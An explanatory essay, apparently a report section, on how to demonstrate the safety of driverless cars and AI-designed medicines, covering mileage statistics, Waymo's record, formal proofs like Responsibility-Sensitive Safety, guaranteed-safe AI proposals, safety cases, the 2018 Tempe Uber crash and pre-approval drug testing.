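The comparison makes Waymo look worse than it should because its death rate and the national rate count miles differently. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, killing one person. The national statistics record one death in 200 miles. If only one of the cars belongs to the fleet, the fleet's record shows one death in 100 miles. A fleet that drove exactly like the humans around it would therefore have a higher death rate than the national one. Adding more miles to the same comparison would not resolve these problems.

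### How many patients regulators expect before approval

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards, sets out the usual numbers of patients in its 1994 guideline E1. The guideline applies to drugs for long-term use against conditions that are not life-threatening, which include psoriasis but not the lung disease that rentosertib treats. The rule of three gives the side-effect rates that trials of this size can rule out.

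| People who take the drug before approval | Highest risk still possible if nobody suffers the harm |
|---|---|
| About 1,500 in all, including short-term use | 1 in 500 |
| 300 to 600 for six months | 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 |
| 100 for one year | 3 in 100 |

Under the guideline, trials before approval are not expected to characterize harms that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. The guideline recommends including more people in some cases, such as when animal tests point to a particular danger or when the drug's benefit is small. Many companies also exceed these numbers because they need larger trials to prove that the drug works. Still, if 3,000 people take a drug, the chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 is only 26 percent. The trials also cannot reveal a harm that takes longer to develop than the longest time anyone has taken the drug.

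An increase in a common illness is even harder to detect, because the rule of three works only for a harm that would almost never occur without the drug. Suppose 1 percent of patients would have a heart attack during a trial anyway, and the drug raises this to 1.2 percent. With 1,500 patients on the drug and 1,500 on placebo, researchers would expect 18 heart attacks against 15, a difference they couldn't distinguish from chance. With the confidence and power that Kalra and Paddock used, they would need about 34,000 patients in each group. Yet the drug would cause 2,000 extra heart attacks among a million users, far more cases than many rare side effects that doctors would recognize at once.

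### When the assumptions fail

The formulas treat all the miles, or all the patients, as repeated trials of the same thing. Real products break both conditions that the standard statistical model for road tests requires. According to Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, the expected number of events must grow in proportion to the distance, and no event may make another more likely.

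Software updates change the system being tested. Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions, arguing that splitting them would leave too little data for each and that studies of automatic emergency braking also combine different products. This is reasonable for measuring the service's record so far, but the old miles are evidence about a new version only to the extent that it behaves like earlier ones. At 4 million miles a week, a version would accumulate about 52 million miles in three months. Even with no deaths, those miles would rule out only rates above 5.8 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly five times the human rate. If Waymo replaced its software every month, no version would come close to 275 million miles.

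The same problem arises in new cities, because an overall rate is an average over the places where the fleet has driven, and one place can differ from the rest. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, found a much lower crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers overall but a 4 percent higher one in Austin, based on a small sample. Atlanta accounts for only 8.6 million of Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths there, those miles would rule out only death rates above 35 per 100 million miles. Engineers have good reasons, based on knowledge of the streets and the software, to expect a car that drives well in Phoenix to drive well in Atlanta, but the death count adds almost no support for that expectation.

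A medicine's molecule stays the same after the trial, but the patients taking it change, since trials often leave out people with kidney disease, pregnant women, or patients who take many other drugs. Suppose 1 in 20 later users has kidney disease, and the drug seriously harms 1 in 100 of them but no one else. The overall risk is then 1 in 2,000, but a trial that excluded kidney patients would find no cases, however many people it enrolled. Replacing a few hundred of the healthy volunteers with kidney patients would be better than adding thousands more healthy volunteers.

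Failures are least independent when many cars depend on one system. In early April 2026, the Chinese company Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, appeared to shut down suddenly across the city of Wuhan. Cars stopped, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed, according to Understanding AI. Apollo Go had announced more than 118 million driverless miles two months earlier. Those miles were little evidence of how likely such a shutdown was, because a shutdown stops the whole fleet at once, so the proper unit is a day of operation. A service that has run for 1,000 days without a citywide failure can rule out only rates above 3 in 1,000 days, about one a year, regardless of fleet size. Failures among patients are closer to independent, since one person's liver failure does not cause another's, although a contaminated batch could injure many at once.

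### Getting by with less data

Counting something more common than deaths reduces the miles of driving needed to compare software with human drivers. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply to *Driving to Safety* on a mailing list for safety engineers, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes, because about a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates. He pointed out that seat belts and airbags will keep most crashes from becoming fatal whoever is driving. This assumes that crashes are fatal about as often with software as with human drivers, which may not hold because software makes different mistakes. In 2023 a human driver struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, but then pulled over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Statistics on ordinary low-speed crashes would not have predicted that kind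 of injury.

Records of less severe crashes are also less complete. Police learn of nearly every road death, but Waymo cites an NHTSA estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes among human drivers go unreported. Analysts have to correct for the missing crashes, so the result depends on how accurate the correction is. Injury crashes seem the best compromise at present, because they are common enough to allow comparisons with a fleet of Waymo's size and serious enough to give some indication of the risk of death.

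Near misses, such as hard braking or passing too close to a cyclist, are even more frequent. To use them, engineers must assume a stable ratio between near misses and crashes. But a car that never detects a pedestrian will not brake for her, and its log may record no near miss. Drug researchers have a better-tested warning sign. Under a rule of thumb called Hy's law, if a drug injures the liver badly enough to cause jaundice, roughly one in ten of those patients will die or need a transplant. A drug that destroys the liver of 1 patient in 10,000 should therefore cause jaundice in about 1 in 1,000, and observing 3,000 patients gives a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case. Looking for jaundice reduces the number of patients needed, but this too depends on the ratio, which doctors derived from older drugs.

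Another way is to start with what the engineers already know. In Bayesian statistics, an analyst sets a range of plausible rates before the test, called a prior, and updates it with the results. The simplest prior for a death rate acts like m imaginary miles added to the real ones. If the car then drives n real miles without a death, the upper bound becomes 3/(m + n). With a prior worth 175 million miles, a car needs only 100 million real ones to reach 275 million. But that prior means the analyst was 95 percent sure before the first real mile that the rate was below 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles. Someone has to justify that belief with simulations, track tests or an earlier version's record, and the company that supplies this evidence wants to sell the car. A regulator could accept the method but count each of an old version's miles as half a mile, or less after a major rewrite of the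 software.

Simulations of past crashes can supply part of such a prior. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one driver. It reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the software would avoid deaths that humans cause, but much weaker evidence about deaths that only software would cause, because those don't occur in crashes between human drivers.

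Regulators could also set a weaker requirement. Kalra and Paddock mention a non-inferiority test, which requires only that the car be no more than a stated amount worse than human drivers. If the permitted amount is 20 percent and the car is actually 20 percent better, the required test distance falls from 11 billion miles to about 2.8 billion. But a car up to 20 percent worse than human drivers would meet the requirement, which is hard to defend to pedestrians who never agreed to the test.

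Betschinske and colleagues reviewed many proposals for shortening road tests and found gaps or other serious weaknesses in all of them. None could fully replace real driving. Kalra and Paddock reached a similar view in 2016 and recommended limited pilot services, under rules that regulators would revise as the cars drove more miles.

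## Judging whether every instance can be guaranteed safe

Miles driven and patients treated can show that failures are rare. Some people also want an assurance that every car or every dose is safe. People use "guarantee" for three claims that are easy to confuse.

| Claim | For a car | For a medicine | Attainable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instance will ever fail | No car in the fleet will ever injure anyone | No patient will ever suffer liver damage | No |
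| The failure rate is below a bound | At most 1 death in 100 million miles | At most 1 liver failure in 1,000 patients | Yes, given enough miles or patients |
| A stated property holds under stated assumptions | The car never hits the one ahead, provided that one brakes no harder than 8 m/s² | The design software never proposes a molecule from a list of known poisons | Yes for some software, but not for a drug's effects on the body |

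No one can guarantee that a self-driving car will never crash. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, describe a car on a highway with other cars close on every side. It cannot stop one of them from swerving into it, and the only way to avoid ever being in that position is to stay in the parking lot.

A bound on the failure rate is attainable, but it applies to a group, so a doctor cannot use it to predict which patients a drug will harm. A proof that a property holds under stated assumptions covers every instance and requires no test driving, but it gives no protection if an assumption is false.

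### Average and worst-case performance

In 2022 driverless cars seemed stuck in testing while other kinds of AI advanced quickly. One explanation was that machine learning had become good on average, but driving also requires reliability in rare, difficult cases. If a driver makes 100 decisions a mile, which is only a guess, the US rate of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles means about one fatal error in 9 billion decisions. A well-known test of handwritten digit recognition has only 10,000 images, so even a perfect score would rule out only error rates above 3 in 10,000. The comparison is rough because most wrong decisions on the road are harmless, but no ordinary accuracy score comes close to measuring the reliability that driving requires.

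The picture of stalled cars is out of date, because driverless taxis now carry the public every day. The difference between average and worst-case performance still matters, since a fleet with a good overall crash record kept driving into construction zones. But the human crash record is also an average, taken over billions of decisions. Nobody has proved anything about how a human driver will behave in the worst case, so a regulator who demanded such a proof for software would be holding it to a higher standard than people.

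### A proof about the distance to the car ahead

Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, wanted a car that never causes a crash, even if others sometimes crash into it. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns common-sense rules such as "do not hit someone from behind" into formulas.

For a car following another in a single lane, the worst case begins when the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows. The rear car keeps speeding up until it reacts, and then brakes only gently. The smallest gap that still prevents a collision is:

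d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

Here v is the speed of the rear car and w is the speed of the car ahead. The rear car has a reaction time of ρ, during which it accelerates at a rate of at most a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b. The car ahead brakes at a rate of at most B. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s (about 34 mph), the reaction time is 0.5 seconds, and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 m/s²:

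d = 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.06 ≈ 25.7 meters

The rear car travels 7.75 meters before it reacts. By then it is going 16 m/s and needs another 32 meters to stop. The car ahead stops in about 14 meters, so the gap between them must be at least about 26 meters to avoid a collision.

The proof that this is always enough works by induction. A car that starts at a safe distance can get into danger only by letting the gap shrink to the minimum. From then on, RSS requires it to accelerate at no more than 2 m/s² during the reaction time and then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula makes the minimum gap long enough for this maneuver, so the car avoids a collision, and the same argument applies the next time the gap shrinks to the minimum. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, to verify this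 part of RSS, which covers distance along the road.

The proof covers every combination of speeds and gaps for any car that obeys the rule, which no amount of test driving could do. It also stays valid when engineers update the rest of the software.

But it holds only if the car ahead brakes no harder than 8 m/s². If that car brakes at 10 m/s², it stops in 11.25 meters, and a rear car that brakes at 4 m/s² hits it at about 11 mph. A larger B would prevent this but require a longer gap. With no limit on B, the gap in the example grows to almost 40 meters, because the car must treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, and normal traffic becomes impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set these values.

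The proof also assumes that the software's measurements of the gap and speeds are correct. The Cruise robotaxi that ran into an articulated bus in 2023 had wrongly estimated where the back of the bus was. A car with the same error could have followed the distance rule perfectly and still crashed, because it would have kept a safe distance from the wrong position.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose using three separate sensing systems, such as cameras, radar and lidar (laser sensors), which decide by majority vote whether a situation is dangerous. If each system misses a danger with probability p, and the misses are independent, the chance that at least two miss it is at most 3p². If p is 1 in 100,000, that chance is at most 3 in 10 billion. Developers could then test each system on about 100,000 hours of driving, whereas testing the combination directly would take a billion hours.

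The saving depends almost entirely on the systems failing independently. If only 1 percent of one system's misses coincide with another's, the chance of a joint miss rises to as much as 3 in 10 million, a thousand times higher. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that sensors fail differently, so that in fog a camera may overlook an object while lidar reports one that is not there. That is plausible, but confirming it by counting joint misses would take about as much driving as the method was meant to save.

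### The campaign for guaranteed-safe AI

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark helped to found, proposes legal requirements for AI systems in *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025). The requirements depend on how many of three traits a system has to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system with one trait would need a safety audit. A system with two would need a quantitative guarantee, meaning that national authorities approve the company's assessment that the risk of major harm is below a set level. A system with all three would need a mathematical proof that people can control it and switch it off.

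The institute argues that controllable tools built for particular jobs can deliver almost all the benefits people expect from AI, including driverless cars and new medicines. It overstates how many lives such tools could save on the roads when it says millions a year, because crashes kill only about 1.2 million people a year worldwide.

The categories don't suit these two products well. The institute counts driverless cars as autonomous but not general, so a car would need a quantitative guarantee only if it also drove as well as a human expert. Otherwise it would need only an audit. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, would also need only an audit, because it is intelligent but neither autonomous nor general. An audit is reasonable for a drug-design program if regulators test the resulting drug separately.

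The essay *Engineering the future*, from Keep The Future Human, defines a guarantee as a probability together with a reason to believe it. A good clinical trial provides a guarantee in this sense. The Future of Life Institute cites the FDA as a precedent, saying that the agency approves only drugs whose side effects fall below an acceptable level. But the FDA sets no single limit for all drugs, and trials are too small to rule out rare harms, so the precedent supports only fairly loose bounds on the failure rate.

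Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, go further and call for mathematical proof. People would specify what a program must and must not do, and AI would write the program along with a proof that it complies. Secure hardware would check the proofs and run only programs that have one. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one takes little computation, and even a hostile AI cannot prove a false theorem. They too compare their scheme with drug approval, in which a company must "prove" safety to the FDA's experts. The comparison is misleading because the company's proof consists of trial results. They also expect that most of the verified programs will not be neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify easily, but a driverless car relies on neural networks to recognize what is around it.

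*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a wider family of methods with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification within the model. In the distance rule, the world model is two cars with limited acceleration and braking, the specification is "do not hit the car ahead", and the verifier is the induction. The family also includes methods that produce only an upper bound on the probability of harm.

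A formula from the same paper connects proofs with failure rates. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the assumptions behind the distance rule fail once in a million hours, a car that drives 3,000 hours a year has a 99.7 percent chance of going a year without such a failure. A fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day covers a million hours daily, so it has only a 37 percent chance of going a single day without one. Few of those failures would cause a crash, but estimating how many still requires data from real roads.

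### Objections about modeling the physical world

A formal proof covers a symbolic description of a product, not how the product behaves in the world. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail, but their proof did not cover the landing itself or a defective transistor in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 percent of the risk in Mars missions to software, which leaves about 80 percent outside the proof. He adds that driverless cars, despite heavy investment, come with no guarantee that they won't crash. Even when a proof about a machine is valid, the buyer still has to find out whether the physical machine matches the one described in the proof.

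Guaranteeing safety is much harder for medicines than for cars. The distance rule needs only a gap, two speeds and four limits. A specification for a molecule would have to define harm to every organ, and the world model would have to predict how the molecule affects each protein it comes into contact with, over years, in patients with different genes and other prescriptions. Dickson reports that in 2022 one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single "minimal" cell, which is much simpler than a human cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Besides faster computers, the model would need measurements of the particular patient's body. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that nobody can deduce from physics alone whether a molecule is toxic to humans.

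One reader of Dickson's post objected that he had exaggerated what the proposals require, because nobody needs to simulate a whole body to prove that a DNA synthesizer cannot make certain known pathogens. This is a good point about synthesizers, but it does not help much with a new medicine, whose dangers nobody has listed yet. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a specification for automated medical research could limit how harmful the proposed molecules may be, but someone would still have to test each molecule in cells, animals and people to find out how harmful it is.

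They also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions, which a world model at least makes explicit. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, counters that this only replaces one problem with another, since someone must now show that the model matches reality. The talk recommends asking directly what could go wrong and why. Dickson and the talk are right that no proof will make a car or a drug safe in every case. Explicit assumptions are still useful for cars, because engineers can monitor them on the road. If a car's records show vehicles ahead braking at 9 m/s², the assumed limit of 8 m/s² is too low, and engineers can raise it before anyone is hurt.

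### Simple guards around a learned component

A less ambitious approach is to put a simpler system around the learned component without proving the component safe. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call guaranteed-safe AI "speculative". They think it is currently infeasible to understand a learned component well enough to rule out faults, so they advise trusting the component as little as possible and adding guards that check its behavior while it runs.

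The distance rule can serve as such a guard. A neural network proposes how fast to drive, and a short conventional program calculates the minimum gap and brakes if the real gap is smaller. Engineers can verify the short program completely even if they cannot explain the network.

A guard can also reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose the network gives a dangerous command once in 10,000 hours and the guard misses 1 in 1,000 of those commands. If the two fail independently, a dangerous command gets through once in 10 million hours. Even if every such command were fatal, that rate would match the EU's indicative figure for deaths. By the rule of three, developers could check the network's rate with 30,000 hours free of dangerous commands, and the guard's rate with 3,000 staged tests free of misses. Checking the combined rate directly would take 30 million hours in which no dangerous command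 got through.

But the guard also has to detect what is on the road. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that in a car this usually requires machine learning, so the guard may miss the same things the network misses. They suggest giving guards different kinds of sensors, using several layers of protection, and dividing the operational design domain into smaller parts. In the bus crash, a guard that directly used the laser readings Cruise's main software rejected might have braked in time.

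A guard that brakes too readily is also dangerous, especially when another car is close behind. Braking was also the wrong response in Cruise's left-turn crash. Engineers therefore have to define a safe response for each situation, which is much harder in an intersection than in a single lane.

Laboratory tests and trials already check the medicines that AI software designs. After approval, a doctor can add another check by testing each patient's blood every month and stopping the drug if signs of liver damage appear. This works only for injuries that develop slowly enough for a monthly test to catch them in time and that heal once the patient stops taking the drug.

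## Building the safety case for a driverless car

A company cannot drive enough miles before release to show that its car is safe, and the available proofs cover only narrow properties. It therefore has to combine many kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), which describes Waymo's method, notes that other industries developed the practice over many years, often after fatal accidents.

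Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, argue that engineers should write the safety argument while they design the car. In their experience, many people in the car industry treat it as a task to finish just before release. Engineers who gather the evidence first tend to build the argument around whatever they already have, a bias that has contributed to serious accidents in aviation.

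### Domain, hazards and requirements

Engineers start by defining the operational design domain, the conditions in which the car is meant to drive. For a robotaxi, these might be city streets with a 25 mph limit, by day and night, in rain but not in snow. Engineers also have to decide what the car does if snow begins during a ride, because it will then be outside its domain with a passenger on board. The safety case must cover more than the vehicle. Waymo's covers the whole ride service, including dispatching, roadside help and the staff who assist cars remotely.

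Next, the engineers list what could go wrong. Waymo sorts hazards into architectural, behavioral and operational ones. A laser sensor that loses power is an architectural hazard, driving too fast past parked cars is a behavioral one, and a worn brake pad that depot staff overlook is an operational one.

Each serious hazard then needs testable requirements. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car. If the robotaxi reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s², it needs about 14.5 meters to stop from 25 mph, but only 9.4 meters from 19 mph. The engineers might therefore require it to slow to 19 mph wherever a parked vehicle could hide a person 10 meters ahead. But if a pedestrian steps out only 3 meters ahead, even a car going 19 mph would hit her before it began to brake. The engineers have to justify this remaining risk in the safety case.

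### The crash in Tempe

Engineers can write requirements only for hazards they have listed. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The car had a human operator, so it was not driverless, but its software was driving. The federal National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

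Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system reported no sensor failures. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

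The software recognized the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to keep false alarms from causing violent braking. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. If it had begun to brake 2.6 seconds before impact, when the software first classified her as a bicycle, it could have stopped several meters short of her, even within Uber's limits on braking.

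The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause of the crash. She had spent about a third of the drive looking down. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. It kept the Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, and a few months before the crash it had cut the crew from two people to one.

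Yet Uber could have known about the missing scenario. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. Apparently nobody had the job of turning those encounters into a requirement. A safety case would also have had to claim that a single operator could catch the software's mistakes, and Uber already had evidence against that claim. It had found 18 operators breaking its phone policy in the 11 months to February 2018.

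After the crash, Uber changed the software to account for jaywalkers and to keep an object's path when its classification changes. In Uber's own simulation, the new version braked in time.

### What the standards cover

The Uber car killed someone without any part malfunctioning. ISO 26262, the established standard for car electronics, covers only malfunctions, so developers of driverless cars need other standards as well.

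| Standard | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Harm from faults in electrical and electronic parts | Harm when every part works as designed |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Harm from limits of the design, the sensors or the software, and from foreseeable misuse | How many unknown dangers may remain |
| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | The whole safety case for a vehicle that drives without supervision | Human supervision of the car, and most details of security |
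| ISO/PAS 8800 | Components that use AI, from design through operation | How to connect their performance to the safety of the whole car |

ISO 21448 fits the Tempe crash best. Engineers who follow it search for conditions that expose a weakness, such as low sun that blinds a camera, and then change the design or shrink the car's operating domain. They must also look for conditions nobody has thought of, for example by exploring real roads. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the standard lists criteria such as ALARP and positive risk balance for judging the remaining risk. But Burton and McDermid point out in *Closing the gaps* (2023) that it gives no guidance on setting a numerical limit. They also expect some unknown conditions will always remain in systems this complex.

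UL 4600, or UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), brings the pieces together in one argument and lists many things developers should consider. It describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* confirms that a company may assess itself without an outside assessor. Compliance therefore shows that a company has considered the listed topics, but a reader still has to judge whether its argument is sound.

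### Adding up the risk over scenarios

Much of the evidence comes from scenario-based testing. A scenario is a type of traffic situation, such as another car cutting in. Engineers collect scenarios from crash records, everyday driving and expert knowledge. They then vary the speeds, distances and weather, and run the variants in simulation, on a track or on the road. Op den Camp and de Gelder advise testing common scenarios as well as difficult ones, to learn how the car performs across its whole domain.

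The results can also produce an estimate of the total risk:

risk per mile = sum over all scenarios of (encounters per mile × chance of a crash × chance of serious injury in a crash)

Suppose another car cuts in once every 100 miles, one in a million cut-ins ends in a crash, and 5 percent of those crashes cause a serious injury. Cut-ins then contribute 0.01 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ serious-injury crashes per mile, or one every 2 billion miles. The table adds two more scenarios, also with invented numbers.

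| Scenario | Encounters | Crashes per encounter | Crashes with serious injury | Serious-injury crashes per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car cuts in | 1 in 100 miles | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5% | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car | 1 in 1,000 miles | 1 in 100,000 | 30% | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Flooded underpass at night | 1 in 100,000 miles | 1 in 100 | 10% | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |

Pedestrians contribute six times as much risk as cut-ins, although the car encounters them a tenth as often. The flooded underpass is very rare but contributes more than the other two combined. If nobody lists it, the sum comes to 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ when the true figure is 1.35 × 10⁻⁸, almost four times as high. More simulations of cut-ins would not reveal the error.

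European research projects are linking scenario databases from different countries to make such omissions less likely. The rate at which new scenarios turn up also indicates how much is missing. By a standard statistical estimate, if 20 of 10,000 recorded conflicts are each the only one of their type, about 20 of the next 10,000 will be of types not yet on the list, provided the roads stay similar. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the rate of discovery of new high-injury scenarios among the factors Waymo can consider before a release.

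The crash probabilities need checking too. To confirm on real roads that no more than one in a million cut-ins ends in a crash, engineers would need 3 million cut-ins without a crash, by the rule of three, or 300 million miles of driving at one cut-in per 100 miles. Simulation can replace that driving only if the simulated sensors, tires and other drivers behave like real ones. Op den Camp and de Gelder therefore want companies to document how they validated every tool, from the scenario database to the dummies on the test track. Engineers could replay several thousand real cut-ins in simulation and compare the simulated distances between cars with the recorded ones. A good match would be reassuring about ordinary cut-ins, but less so about the rare ones that end in a crash.

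### The argument for one hazard

The engineers can now connect their evidence to a claim. A short version for the pedestrian behind the parked car could look like this:

- Main claim: within its domain, the robotaxi poses no unreasonable risk to people who step out from behind parked vehicles.
  - Argument: the car avoids a crash if it is going slowly enough, reacts in time and brakes hard enough. Some people will still step out too close, so the remaining crashes need a claim of their own.
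    - Speed claim: the car passes vehicles that could hide a person at 19 mph or less. Evidence: speeds in simulation and on test drives.
    - Reaction claim: the car begins to brake within half a second of the person becoming visible. Evidence: track tests with moving dummies, and the software's results on recorded scenes.
    - Braking claim: the car brakes at 7 m/s² or more, even on wet roads. Evidence: brake tests, and an analysis of brake faults under ISO 26262.
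    - Remaining-risk claim: crashes with people who step out less than 10 meters ahead stay within the risk limit. Evidence: counts of such encounters on recorded drives, and injury statistics.

Engineers often draw such trees in a standard format called Goal Structuring Notation. Its main benefit is that a reviewer can see which claim each test supports, then look for ways the main claim could be false even if all the evidence is true. For example, every dummy might have been the size of an adult, or the brake tests might have used new tires. At Waymo, a team that did not develop or run the tests writes the safety case, partly to make such gaps easier to find and to counter the tendency to look only for favorable evidence.

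### What learned components change

The reaction claim is the hardest to support because it depends on a neural network that recognizes people. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) point out in *What's Really Different with AI?* that such a network is opaque even to its engineers, and that a tiny change in an image can greatly change its output. The evidence must therefore include the training and test data. If the data contain few children, wheelchair users or people with umbrellas, a high average score is weak evidence that the network detects them well.

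Engineers also have to translate the score into a claim about the car. Suppose the network misses a pedestrian in 1 of every 100 images, and the camera takes ten images a second. To miss her for half a second, the network must fail on five images in a row. If the failures were independent, the chance of that would be 1 in 10 billion. But the five images are almost the same, so a network that fails on one will probably fail on the others, and the true figure could be close to 1 in 100. Nolte and colleagues note that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes engineers have already analyzed the safety of the whole car, and offers no specific method for linking that analysis to the network's performance.

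They also argue that people blame AI for difficulties that come from the open road. Nobody can foresee every situation a car will meet, whether or not its software uses AI. The Tempe crash supports this argument. The fatal flaw seems to have been an assumption about where pedestrians cross, and a conventional program with the same assumption could have made the same error.

Burton and McDermid limit their proposals to learned components that do specific tasks within a larger system. If one network turns camera images directly into steering and braking, engineers cannot easily test detection and braking separately. They would have to organize the pedestrian argument differently and rely more on tests of the complete car.

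### How Waymo approves a release

According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company reviews its cars' readiness before it makes safety-relevant software updates, expands into new areas or introduces new vehicles. The evidence comes from testing in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads, all described in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). A trained operator sat in the driver's seat for most of the company's early road miles.

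The 2025 paper by Favarò and colleagues sets out twelve criteria for the review. For one, engineers simulate conflicts that other road users start and compare the software's responses with a benchmark, such as a model of an unimpaired driver who always watches the road. For another, they combine real and simulated crashes to predict a crash rate and compare it with a human benchmark. The others include compliance with traffic rules, behavior near pedestrians and cyclists, cybersecurity, and how often the car stops where it shouldn't. For each software bug, engineers assume the worst plausible injury it could cause.

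At Waymo, a Safety Board approves the targets before the review begins. The specialists responsible for each method then report to a committee of senior leaders, which makes a recommendation, and the board decides. Waymo does not combine the results into one number, because Favarò and colleagues consider a fully quantitative total "not currently achievable". No criterion automatically outranks the rest, though single events have blocked releases.

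The board also decides how to release the software. It can exclude dense fog, introduce the software to the fleet in stages, and cap the miles driven in each city. Suppose a new version were ten times as deadly as human drivers, at about 11 deaths per 100 million miles. With a cap of 1 million miles, the expected number of deaths would be about 0.1. The cap limits the harm while engineers compare the software's performance with their predictions, although it doesn't make the software safer.

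Remote assistance is part of the system under review. A car in a confusing situation can contact a human agent for information. The agent does not drive, and Waymo says the software remains in control and does not rely on the agent's answer alone. The safety case must cover agents who answer late or incorrectly, as well as cars that fail to request help.

Waymo (2025) reports that TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, audited its remote assistance and safety case programs. The auditors reviewed policies, interviewed staff and watched remote-assistance work for several days. They confirmed that both programs follow guidance from an industry consortium, and that the safety case program also meets ISO 15026-2, a standard for safety arguments. The audit is useful evidence that Waymo follows its own process, but much weaker evidence that the process keeps dangerous software off the road. The process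 did not prevent the construction-zone failures of 2026.

Outsiders cannot check the most important step, whether a particular version met its targets. Favarò and colleagues left the targets out of their paper, saying that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. That is a fair reason not to propose Waymo's numbers as a standard for everyone, but it does not explain why the company could not publish them. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether a version passed easily or barely, or whether a target has become weaker since the last release.

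### Keeping the argument current

A safety case applies to one version of the software in particular places, so engineers have to maintain the case after release. Loba and colleagues include this maintenance in their proposed life cycle. ISO 21448 requires companies to monitor, among other things, whether they estimated the remaining risk accurately.

The tree shows what to reexamine after a change. If engineers retrain the network that recognizes people, they need new evidence for the reaction claim, but the brake tests remain valid. A claim can also fail when the software stays the same. Suppose people stepped out less than 10 meters ahead of the car once every 50,000 miles on the recorded drives, but do so once every 10,000 miles in a new city with crowded street markets. The remaining crashes there would be about five times as frequent, and the remaining-risk claim might no longer hold.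 The company would have to slow the cars further or keep them away from the markets. Nolte and colleagues write that in severe cases, a company with a good safety culture must be able to ground the whole fleet until engineers have dealt with the problem.

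## Testing an AI-designed medicine before approval

A drug maker must also gather evidence before release, but has less choice about what to collect. Every new drug goes through roughly the same series of tests, whether a chemist or a computer designed the molecule. Each test can detect some kinds of harm but not others.

| Filter | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Computer prediction | Molecules that resemble known poisons | Harm with no precedent in the training data |
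| Cell tests | Direct damage to cells, blocked heart channels | Harm that involves several organs or the immune system |
| Animal tests | Organ damage at high doses | Harm specific to humans |
| Phase 1 | Common effects that appear quickly in healthy people | Slow or rare effects, and effects that only sick people suffer |
| Phase 2 | Lack of benefit, common side effects in patients | Harm to fewer than about 1 patient in 100 |
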